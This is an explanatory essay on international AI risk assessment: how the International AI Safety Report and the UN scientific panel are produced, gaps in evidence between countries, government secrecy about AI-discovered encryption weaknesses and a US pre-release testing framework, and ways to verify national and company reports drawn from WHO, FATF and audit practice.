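The governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit wanted a shared scientific basis for decisions about advanced AI, which led to the International AI Safety Report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition with a team of more than 30. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, the Quebec AI institute where Bengio works, provided the secretariat.

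Specialists reviewed the early drafts. A combined draft then went to advisers nominated by governments and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The published list of nominating governments includes China but not the United States.

The 2026 edition is narrower than the first. It concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. The report covers the remaining subjects in more depth, but readers can no longer use it to track omitted subjects such as bias from one edition to the next.

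The report shows little of the disagreement among governments. The writers consider each reviewer's comments and adopt those they think appropriate, without a vote, and the chair has final responsibility. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes one formal dissent, in the interim edition of May 2024, in which Ireland's representative objected that the general tone was "excessively negative". Readers could not tell from the dissent whether other advisers agreed but kept quiet.

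The text includes disagreements about the science. For example, the 2026 summary describes it as plausible that AI progress will slow, continue at its current pace, or accelerate dramatically by 2030. This range reflects real uncertainty, but it does not show how many experts expect each outcome. The edition also uses OECD scenarios and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute to make the possibilities more specific.

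The text carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any writer, adviser or supporting government. A country's nomination of an adviser therefore does not prove that its government accepts the findings.

### The UN scientific panel

The UN's panel may only review existing research, so it cannot commission a survey in a country that nobody has studied. Its members serve in a personal capacity and include two each from China and the United States, although the US government opposes the panel.

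The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its preliminary report as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in every detail. The report can therefore include findings that a few members doubt, but readers cannot tell which ones. The panel also has a mandate to document disagreement and identify gaps in knowledge. Its report lists several areas where the panel could not draw confident conclusions, including how AI affects jobs, how much it helps non-state groups make biological weapons, and whether rules for AI work in practice.

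Governments disagreed about how much control they should have over the UN's AI panel. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that these countries wanted a modest channel for governments to guide the panel's administration, and more say over nominations. Richer countries strongly opposed any such channel. Both sides wanted to keep technology companies from influencing the panel, but four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms.

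The resolution that created the panel also left its working procedures vague. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of all member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest and on approving reports. The AI panel has no such plenary, which makes it more independent of governments but leaves no obvious place to settle a complaint about its methods.

The UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report* are only partly independent. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir are members of the panel and senior advisers to the report, and the panel repeatedly cites the report. If both conclude that developers cannot reliably control autonomous AI systems, their agreement is somewhat stronger evidence than a conclusion from one source, but weaker than agreement between two independent sources.

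### Evidence gaps between countries

Both reviews acknowledge that their evidence covers some countries much better than others. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. They also write that AI-assisted fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images are well documented, but there is limited systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. Without such data, documented cases can show that a harm exists but not where it is worst.

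The UN panel finds that evidence on AI's impacts comes mostly from high-income, English-language settings, and that economic studies disproportionately cover rich countries, large firms and formal jobs. Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The panel also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on governing AI.

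A global average can be misleading when studies cover some languages more than others. In an invented example, a review covers 40 studies of chatbots that answer medical questions. In 36 of them, users write in English and 2% of the answers are dangerous. In the other four, users write in languages with little training data and 10% are dangerous. The average across the studies is 2.8%. If half of all users write in languages with little training data, the average across users is 6%, more than twice as high. Reviewers can correct for this when they know how many people each study represents, but not when nobody has studied a language at all.

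As an example of the problem, the panel cites medical errors in machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. "Smallpox" became "syphilis", and "intravenous antibiotics" became "intravenous insecticides". Testing the same medical system in English would have missed both errors.

The panel also contrasts evidence on jobs from the United States and Denmark. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel treats this as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but part of the contrast could come from the choice of workers, because the American figure covers one age group and the panel does not limit the Danish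 finding to young workers. Researchers could check this by applying one study's method to both countries.

One map in the preliminary report directly compares countries by how many AI data sets and models are available in their native languages, on a scale from 0.02 to 0.89. Widely used languages such as English count for a country only if at least half its people speak them as a mother tongue. English models therefore don't count for Kenya, where many people use English but learned another language first. That rule makes sense for measuring whether AI serves people in their first language, but it would understate how many Kenyans can use an English chatbot.

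The panel suggests that its findings should be comparable across regions because it is a scientific body. A common team and method help, but they cannot make up for missing studies. These gaps could also lead readers to underestimate some countries' risks. Fournier-Tombs suggests that a country with little AI adoption has little AI risk, which is reasonable for errors made by the AI systems the country uses. But adoption is a poor guide to the risk of attacks from abroad. The panel considers the global South especially vulnerable to misuse because its defences are weaker.

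### Whether consensus understates risk

Critics of joint scientific reports worry that a group will publish only what its most cautious member accepts. Suppose five experts put the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack at 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. The highest minimum all five would accept is 1%, although the middle estimate is 10%. A report that said "at least 1%" would be accurate but would give most readers too low an impression of the risk. The group could avoid this by publishing all five estimates, or by stating "at least 10%" and letting the two experts with lower estimates disagree.

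The IPCC is the usual comparison for international AI assessments. Scientists write its long reports, but representatives of 195 governments approve the summaries for policymakers line by line. Pouget and colleagues note that critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions to reach political compromise. Governments of oil-exporting countries may have reasons to prefer milder wording, and governments that host AI companies could have similar reasons.

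This criticism applies less directly to the two AI reviews, because governments do not approve their texts. Scientists can still be too cautious in their claims, and some work for companies with an interest in the findings. But the one formal dissent in the safety report's interim edition was that the report was too alarming, and a group that wants to agree can also keep a warning that some members think is exaggerated.

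Defenders of government approval reply that a cautious finding governments have accepted can achieve more than a bolder one they can ignore. Pouget and colleagues write that the IPCC's political support makes it easier for governments to use its findings in national and international policy. They also value the process of reaching agreement, because the officials who take part also work on related negotiations. A delegate who has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dispute it in treaty talks a year later. Acceptance does not guarantee action, though, and Pouget and colleagues describe shared scientific understanding as necessary but not sufficient for cooperation.

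A stronger objection to using the IPCC's method for AI is that its reports typically take five to seven years. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would grow about 380-fold in five years. The trend may not last that long, but a summary that governments spent years approving would describe systems no longer in use.

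In 2024 Pouget and colleagues proposed two reports to avoid the trade-off. Governments would help write a broad UN report over several years, and independent scientists would write a narrow annual report on advanced AI. Pouget and colleagues warned that a UN report written by scientists alone might dilute the treatment of AI risk without gaining political support. The UN chose something close to the model they warned against, with a panel that covers many subjects, works without government approval and reports every year.

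The biodiversity panel's process is a possible compromise. Its member states help decide an assessment's scope and questions before the experts begin, and they approve the summary in less detail than governments do at the IPCC. For AI, governments could agree on the indicators and definitions first and leave the results to the experts. A government that had already accepted the definition of a serious incident would find it harder to reject the count, and nobody would need to negotiate each sentence afterwards.

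The UN panel can respond faster with thematic briefs than with its annual report, but Oweke notes that the briefs get less scientific scrutiny. The panel presented a brief on testing AI in local languages at a summit in Barbados in November 2026. Guterres called the future panel the world's "early warning system" when he launched the search for its members in 2025 (the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*). A review of published research is poorly suited to early warning because researchers usually publish after a danger has appeared. Incident reports and model tests would give earlier signals, but the panel has no right to demand either.

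### Who should host the work

| Possible host | Who takes part | What it now contributes | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | All UN members may join the dialogue | Annual scientific review and debate | US opposition; no duty on states to report |
| OECD | Mostly high-income countries | Incident data, company reports, policy database | Limited membership |
| Network of AI testing institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Joint tests and guidance | China is outside |
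| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding countries | Too new to have a record | The named founders include no G7 country |

Pouget and colleagues considered the OECD and the institutes' network as hosts for the independent annual report. They also suggested the International Science Council, a worldwide body of scientific organisations, which has less political baggage but less secure funding.

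The UN has the widest participation. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, days after the panel released its preliminary report. A co-chair of one session put attendance at 170 countries (transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*). Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined such talks (UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*).

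Comparability came up repeatedly in that session. Its Costa Rican co-chair argued that "Concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence", because the countries with the most computing power have more influence over which risks and languages testers measure. She proposed that before the 2027 dialogue, states agree on shared terms, comparable risk classifications, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and tests in several languages. Under her proposal, countries could keep different laws and introduce the measures at different speeds.

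Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, said that Japan and its partners in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), especially Singapore, were comparing the Hiroshima framework with ASEAN's own framework for advanced AI. They had found some gaps but many more similarities, and he attributed most of the gaps to social and cultural differences. Syed Ahmed of the Indian company Infosys was less optimistic. His company had used an AI model to try to match rules to each other, and found that rules using the same word could require different work. He said that "transparency" in an international standard means that people can explain a model's behaviour, while in the EU's AI Act it means that a provider can supply evidence such as system logs.

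Frameworks agree more often on general principles than on individual requirements, so a monitor would learn more by asking governments whether a provider must keep logs, and for how long, than by asking whether they require "transparency".

Nine days after the Geneva meeting ended, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters there. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and global governance and help make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Guterres attended the signing,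 which suggests that he did not see the new body simply as a rival to the UN.

The organisation's stated aims do not include collecting national risk assessments, but it could become useful for this because its founders include countries outside the OECD and the institutes' network. If it developed its own definitions and reporting forms, a country that belonged to it and also took part in the UN dialogue might have to report the same incident twice in different ways.

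China has also supported a role for the UN. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes Beijing as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. On 23 September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" over superintelligence, President Trump's term for AI. Anews' *US totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence* (2026) reports that he also urged each country to regulate AI for its own people. At the same meeting, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for international cooperation.

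Kratsios argued against control, which a monitor that only collected and compared evidence would not have. The United States already shares evidence through its testing centre's work with the institutes' network and an agreement with China to exchange notices of AI incidents. But it opposed the UN panel, even though the panel is not allowed to recommend policies. *Why the US shows little interest in global AI governance* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the United States was one of only two countries to vote against the panel in February 2026, and that it prefers to work with "like-minded nations". The commentary has an obvious political purpose, but the vote suggests that denying a UN monitor regulatory powers would not be enough to win American support. A monitor run by the OECD or the institutes' network might have a better chance, but it would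 leave out China.

Guterres made his November call for a global framework at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN held with Barbados. The framework would include independent oversight, common safety measures, coordinated testing and basic transparency requirements. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he also wanted comparable assessments and common terminology, but not a single model for every country. National authorities would need comparable assessments and common terminology before they could combine their findings.

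Guterres's call for a global AI safety framework is a political appeal that no state has to act on. Its timetable is unclear, as AFP quoted him as asking states to develop the framework within the next year, while dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes him as asking them to "begin discussions". Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres has also proposed a fund to help countries test AI under local conditions, with an initial target of about US$3 billion, but the hosts' declaration names no donors.

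France is promoting a parallel effort, the Paris Call. President Macron told the Bridgetown summit by video that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, up from six countries and ten companies two weeks earlier. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles before they can sell in a market. If large markets applied this condition, the Call would have some of the force that the UN appeal lacks.

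Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December 2026, said he would advise his successor to pay particular attention to controlling AI. According to the *Preliminary Report* page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the second Global Dialogue will meet in New York in May 2027, and the panel's next annual report will inform it. That is the next scheduled meeting at which all UN members could consider both the proposed framework and Costa Rica's list of common terms and forms.

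## Secrecy, misreporting and ways to check what states report

Common terms and forms would help only if governments reported fully and honestly. A government may leave a danger off a form because it has good reasons to keep quiet or because it doesn't know about the danger, and outsiders may not be able to tell which.

### Why a national report may be incomplete

National security is the hardest reason for secrecy to argue with. A register that named the weak points of a power grid would help attackers, so governments keep some of their evidence classified. Rivalry between states adds to the secrecy. According to Constantin's *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (2026), American intelligence officials fear that China could steal AI companies' work on breaking encryption and use it.

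Company secrets matter because a developer might not offer its next model to a government that published an embarrassing result. Developers also have investors to consider. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how both companies, which hope to go public soon, are trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses are sound while assuring governments that their models don't pose unacceptable risks.

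Governments may also understate AI risks because they want investment, and most would like to look prepared. A minister who hopes to attract a data centre, for example, gains little from publishing a list of AI failures in local hospitals. But a country that hopes for aid may overstate its weaknesses, and a security agency that wants a larger budget may overstate a threat. A monitor therefore can't correct for bias by raising every risk rating a little.

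Many governments also lack the capacity to assess frontier models. The 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have to govern models built elsewhere, by companies they cannot license or tax. Four in five of the public bodies in the study had mandates that predate general-purpose AI. The study also cites the British think tank Chatham House's argument that meaningful global coordination is blocked while private firms hold the data on what models can do.

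A reporting form could require governments to give a reason for every blank: "not assessed", "no access to the model", or "assessed but withheld". The third answer would work only if governments used it routinely. If a government withheld only bad news, the label would reveal that there was some, and officials would stop using it.

### Weaknesses in encryption

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

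VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the private talks had begun in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, and CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

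The NSA and two other American agencies issued the first public warning on 2 December. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said it had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. He would not identify the algorithms, and said questions about who made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA".

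| Who | How they learned | What they knew by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | From their own tests, on dates they withheld | The weaknesses and the methods |
| NSA and CAISI | From the companies, in talks that began in the summer | What the companies had reported |
| Britain's cyber security centre | From the US, through classified channels | At least that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to current systems |
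| Cloudflare, an internet security company | In a briefing | Enough for its chief executive to call it "a big deal" |
| EU governments | Unclear | Incomplete information, by their own account |
| The public | From announcements on 2–5 December | That weaknesses existed, but not in which algorithms |

LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists* reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said he could not yet give all the details. A private American company was therefore better informed than the public and possibly than some allied governments. *AMERIKANCI DRŽE EVROPSKU UNIJU "U MRAKU"*, from the Serbian outlet Kurir, relays a Politico story in which European officials complained that they had to assess the risks and calm the public without reliable information. The Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel expected the key information to arrive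 late, which he called very problematic.

Bangla Mirror's *Europe calls to beef up cybersecurity against AI, quantum threats* (2026) reports that an EU spokesman nevertheless said Europe shared the American assessment, and that Germany's cyber security agency issued a similar warning. A monitor would be wrong to count the American, British, German and EU statements as four independent findings. Britain learned of the discovery from the United States, and Germany and the EU responded after the American announcement, so all four statements may rest on evidence from a few companies and the NSA's interpretation of it.

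There is a good case for withholding the methods. Anyone who had them could attack systems that are still in use, and defenders don't need them, because the remedy is the same whichever algorithm is weak. They should move to the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. The warning contained enough information for people to act on, but not enough for an official in another country to rate the risk, which would require some idea of how soon an attack could work and what it would affect.

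Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. Britain kept its existing timetable, which gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. An outsider can't tell whether the companies have more to fear, can simply move faster, or know something that the British planners don't.

Partial disclosure also caused confusion. Two days before the American warning, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new standards. It had first shown the work to outside cryptographers and the government. Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026) notes that it was unclear at first whether the agencies' warning referred to this research. Readers who assumed it did could have concluded that the new standards were the weak part and delayed adopting them. One sentence from the NSA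 on 2 December could have prevented this without helping an attacker.

### The American framework for testing models before release

The US government kept the details of a danger secret in the encryption case, and it has also kept secret its procedure for testing unreleased models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

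The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. In December VandeHei compared it to "a secret regulatory regime" and reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. He did not name the models, and no official has confirmed his report.

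If he is right, the public record is a biased sample. For example, officials might review 12 models, find three too dangerous and persuade the developers to hold them back. Other governments could test only the nine that were released, and would find no serious danger in them. They might conclude that American developers rarely build dangerous models, even though a quarter of those reviewed were dangerous. They would also get no warning about the dangerous abilities, which a developer in another country might reach a few months later.

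Secrecy can make a country look worse as well as better. The readiness index by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh relies on public evidence, so a government that secretly blocked several models would get no credit for it.

A foreign regulator who sees a new American model on sale cannot tell whether officials approved it, asked for changes or never saw it. The government could, for example, publish the number of models it reviewed, the number it delayed and the broad type of danger without exposing any weakness. The totals would probably have to cover half a year or more to avoid identifying a company.

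### How the World Health Organization checks self-reports

Health officials have dealt with similar problems for longer, and researchers have tested those officials' methods against a real disaster. The International Health Regulations require 196 states to report every year to the World Health Organization (WHO) on their ability to detect and handle outbreaks. Since 2018, each government has used a standard form to rate itself on a five-level scale for abilities such as laboratory testing and surveillance.

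Nobody outside the government has to agree with those ratings, so in 2016 the WHO introduced the Joint External Evaluation, which a country has to request. The government first scores itself from 1 to 5 on a longer set of indicators. A team of experts from other countries and international organisations then visits for about a week, questions officials and inspects sites. The team and its hosts agree on the final scores, and the WHO publishes the report. More than 100 countries have completed an evaluation, including the United States in 2016.

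Researchers who have compared the two kinds of score have tended to find that governments rate themselves more highly than visiting evaluators do. Governments may be exaggerating, but there are other possible reasons. The annual form and the external evaluation have different indicators, countries often complete them in different years, and officials may honestly believe that a plan on paper works.

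A monitor could use the gap between countries' own scores and inspectors' scores to adjust reports from countries that nobody has visited. Suppose 100 countries give themselves an average of 3.6 out of 5, and inspectors who visit 20 of them lower those countries' average from 3.6 to 2.9. Subtracting 0.7 from the other 80 scores would correct their average if the 20 were typical. But countries that invite inspectors probably have less to hide, so the gap for the others may be larger. The adjustment would also be unreliable for any single country if individual gaps ranged from zero to two points.

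COVID-19 showed that countries' self-reports should have given little reassurance. In *The Lancet*, as the pandemic began, Kandel and colleagues (2020) analysed the annual reports of 182 countries and classed 104 (57%) as operationally ready for an outbreak of a new disease. Hospitals in many of those countries were soon overwhelmed.

External scores did not predict the outcome much better. Haider and colleagues (2020) tested the Joint External Evaluation and the Global Health Security Index, which outside researchers compile from public information, against how quickly each country detected its first COVID-19 case and its deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. The two sets of scores correlated strongly with each other (0.82) but only weakly with deaths (0.37 for the external evaluation and 0.31 for the index). In a model that adjusted for age, each additional point on the external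 evaluation was associated with 1% fewer deaths, with a margin of error from 4% fewer to 2% more. Each additional percentage point of people aged 65 or over was associated with 10% more deaths.

A larger study by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022), covering 177 countries up to September 2021, found no meaningful link between the preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Higher trust in government and in other people was linked to fewer infections, but neither the annual form nor the visits measured trust.

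Scores on the Global Health Security Index may predict mortality better than these results suggest, because well-prepared countries tend to count their dead more completely. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) used age-adjusted estimates of all excess deaths and found that countries with higher scores had lower mortality. However, the result did not hold with two other sets of estimates that rely more on officially reported deaths.

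For AI, a visit can establish whether a government described its laboratories or reporting channels accurately, but not whether these will matter in a crisis. That would require checking the indicators against real events, and AI has not yet had an event on the scale of COVID-19.

### How countries review each other on money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) gives governments much less choice about outside review. A team of specialists in law, finance and policing from other countries reads the country's written evidence and then spends about two weeks or more interviewing officials and firms. The team drafts a report with ratings, delegates from all the members debate it, and the FATF publishes it. The country under review can dispute a rating but cannot veto it.

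The reviewers rate both technical compliance, meaning whether the country's laws and institutions meet each of 40 recommendations, and effectiveness, meaning whether the system achieves 11 outcomes, such as convicting launderers and seizing their money. The FATF added the effectiveness ratings because countries could pass the right laws and hardly use them. Its *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) found that 76% of countries had satisfactorily adopted the 40 recommendations, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still struggled to act effectively on their risks.

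After a bad review, the FATF can place a country with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list", and banks then treat customers from that country with more suspicion. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country joins the list. Governments therefore have equally strong reasons to fix their laws and to prepare carefully for the inspectors and hide what they can.

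Peer reviewers can also miss poor risk assessment. In 2018, the FATF's reviewers gave Britain the highest rating for understanding its money-laundering risks and coordinating its response. Yet Britain was one of eight countries in which Ferwerda and Reuter later found no more than minimal competence at risk assessment. The two judgements differ somewhat in scope, since the FATF also rated coordination and policy. Still, police officers and regulators from other countries seem to have been satisfied by a document that specialists in risk assessment found poor. A team reviewing an AI risk rating would need someone who knows how to estimate probabilities as well as people who know AI.

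### Visits by peers

An AI version of these visits could examine a country's incident reports, its testing institute and its emergency plans. Visitors would learn the most from records they chose themselves. If a ministry claimed to answer every serious incident report within 15 days, they could pick 30 reports at random and read the files. If the ministry actually answers 80% on time, the visitors have a 99.9% chance of finding at least one late answer (1 − 0.8^30). If it answers 98% on time, the chance is only 45%. A small sample therefore exposes a badly false claim but often misses a slightly false one, and it can't reveal incidents that nobody recorded.

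The most serious objection is that no government would let officials from a rival state read classified assessments of its weak points. The United States, for example, would not show the NSA's model reviews to a team that included China. The visitors would see only the open parts of the system, not the parts that matter, and might still approve all of it. The WHO and FATF examples don't fully answer this objection, because hospitals and banks are less secret than signals intelligence.

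Visiting reviewers can partly work around secrecy by checking procedures instead of findings. They can find out whether anyone assesses frontier models, how often, who reads the results and whether a bad result has ever changed a decision, without learning what the result was. A government could refuse, and the reviewers would record that in their report. The host government should be able to object to individual reviewers but not choose the whole team, because reviewers whose own governments will soon be reviewed already have a reason to be lenient.

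### Repeating each other's tests

When a government states that a model is safe enough to release, another government with the same test protocol could rerun the tests. Joint exercises have shown that this takes careful work even among friendly governments. Rerunning the tests has a large advantage over a visit as a check on honesty, because the second government does not have to rely on what the first chose to show it.

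However, a second government usually can't access a model before its release, when a warning would be most useful. In the encryption case, sharing a protocol would also have been dangerous, because a test of whether a model can find the weakness comes close to instructions for finding it. The protocol would have to stay within a small group, and other states would again have to trust what that group reported.

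Much of this problem disappears once a model goes on sale, because other governments can then test it themselves. If a government had cleared a model privately and institutes in three other countries later found a serious danger in it, the first government would have to explain itself. Fear of that embarrassment might discourage false assurances even if the others tested only one model in five. It would do nothing about models that never reach the market. A developer may also change the safeguards between the private test and the launch, so the government that tested first would need to record the exact version and settings it tested and publish them on the day of release.

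### Confidential sharing with public summaries

A second government can add some assurance without publishing the evidence, as Britain did in the encryption case when it received the details in confidence and then told the public that the discovery was valid. Jackson and colleagues recommend a form of this for AI risk models, in which some readers get more detail than others, alongside independent evaluation.

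Countries outside the circle object that they have to trust a summary by the state that holds the evidence, and that its closest allies are not neutral witnesses. Britain's confirmation would probably carry less weight in Beijing or Brasília than in Ottawa. But a wider circle makes a leak more likely, and a secret shared with all UN members would probably not stay secret for long. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking a secret in a year and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 10 recipients and 63% with 100.

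Governments could ease this trade-off by sending fewer details to more countries. A short notice could state whether the weakness affects systems now in use, which protective step to take, which government has confirmed the finding, when the first government learned of the weakness, and when it expects to publish more. None of this would help an attacker much. By 5 December the public already had the first three items but not the last two, which would let outsiders judge whether a government had held back a warning.

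A government might object to fixed publication dates because it can't know in June whether a flaw will be safe to describe in December. It could instead set a date for a review, and then either publish or announce a new date. It would still control how soon it published. Constantin, summarising VandeHei's report, writes that the companies' disclosures pushed the NSA to warn the public sooner than even the companies expected, so official secrecy does not always mean delay. That pressure came from several companies knowing the same secret, and a government that was the only one to know would have been under less.

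### Outside review of company claims

National reports on frontier AI rely heavily on what developers tell governments. If a developer's account is wrong, every government that repeats it will be wrong in the same way. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines one remedy. An independent reviewer checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, the document that sets out how it will keep catastrophic risks acceptable. Twelve companies had published such frameworks by May 2025. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to having outsiders review their compliance.

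The proposed reviews range from light to thorough. In the lightest, a large accounting firm would look at a company's published documents and organisation charts, and the company would only acknowledge that a review had taken place. In the most thorough, accountants and subject experts would also interview staff, read internal reports and examine the technical systems every 12 months. The company would publish a summary, privately give key outsiders the detailed results, and delay certain actions until it complied in the most important areas. A monitor would learn almost nothing from a light review, but many governments could use the same thorough one.

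Reviews may improve behaviour before anyone reads them. Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and sometimes tell auditors about problems they have not raised with senior managers. But some employees may withhold information for fear of the consequences. Reviews also help rival companies, because some developers define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have released and would otherwise have to guess how careful those competitors are.

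Outside reviews raise a security concern because a reviewer might see how a company protects its model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services found a faulty setting during a security review and later used it to reach sensitive data at the bank Capital One. Companies can reduce the risk by logging every file a reviewer opens, splitting access among several people and keeping the most sensitive documents in a guarded room. Banks and cloud providers already let private firms review their security, which also helps them find and fix weaknesses.

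False assurance is harder to deal with. A company can comply fully with a weak framework. For example, a company that promised to test for biological misuse once a year could pass its review while releasing a new model every month, and a government might then pass on the result as evidence that the risk was low. The company would normally also choose and pay the reviewer, which gives the reviewer a reason to be lenient.

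Governments could reduce the second problem by approving a list of reviewers and assigning them, while the company still pays. They would need adequacy reviews to address the first problem. These examine whether the framework would keep the risk acceptable if the company followed it, and Homewood and colleagues set them aside as a separate subject. Adequacy reviews are harder to carry out because, as Jackson and colleagues report, experts have not agreed on what good AI risk modelling looks like. A reviewer could still ask the company what evidence would make it stop a release, and then check whether anyone there was collecting it.
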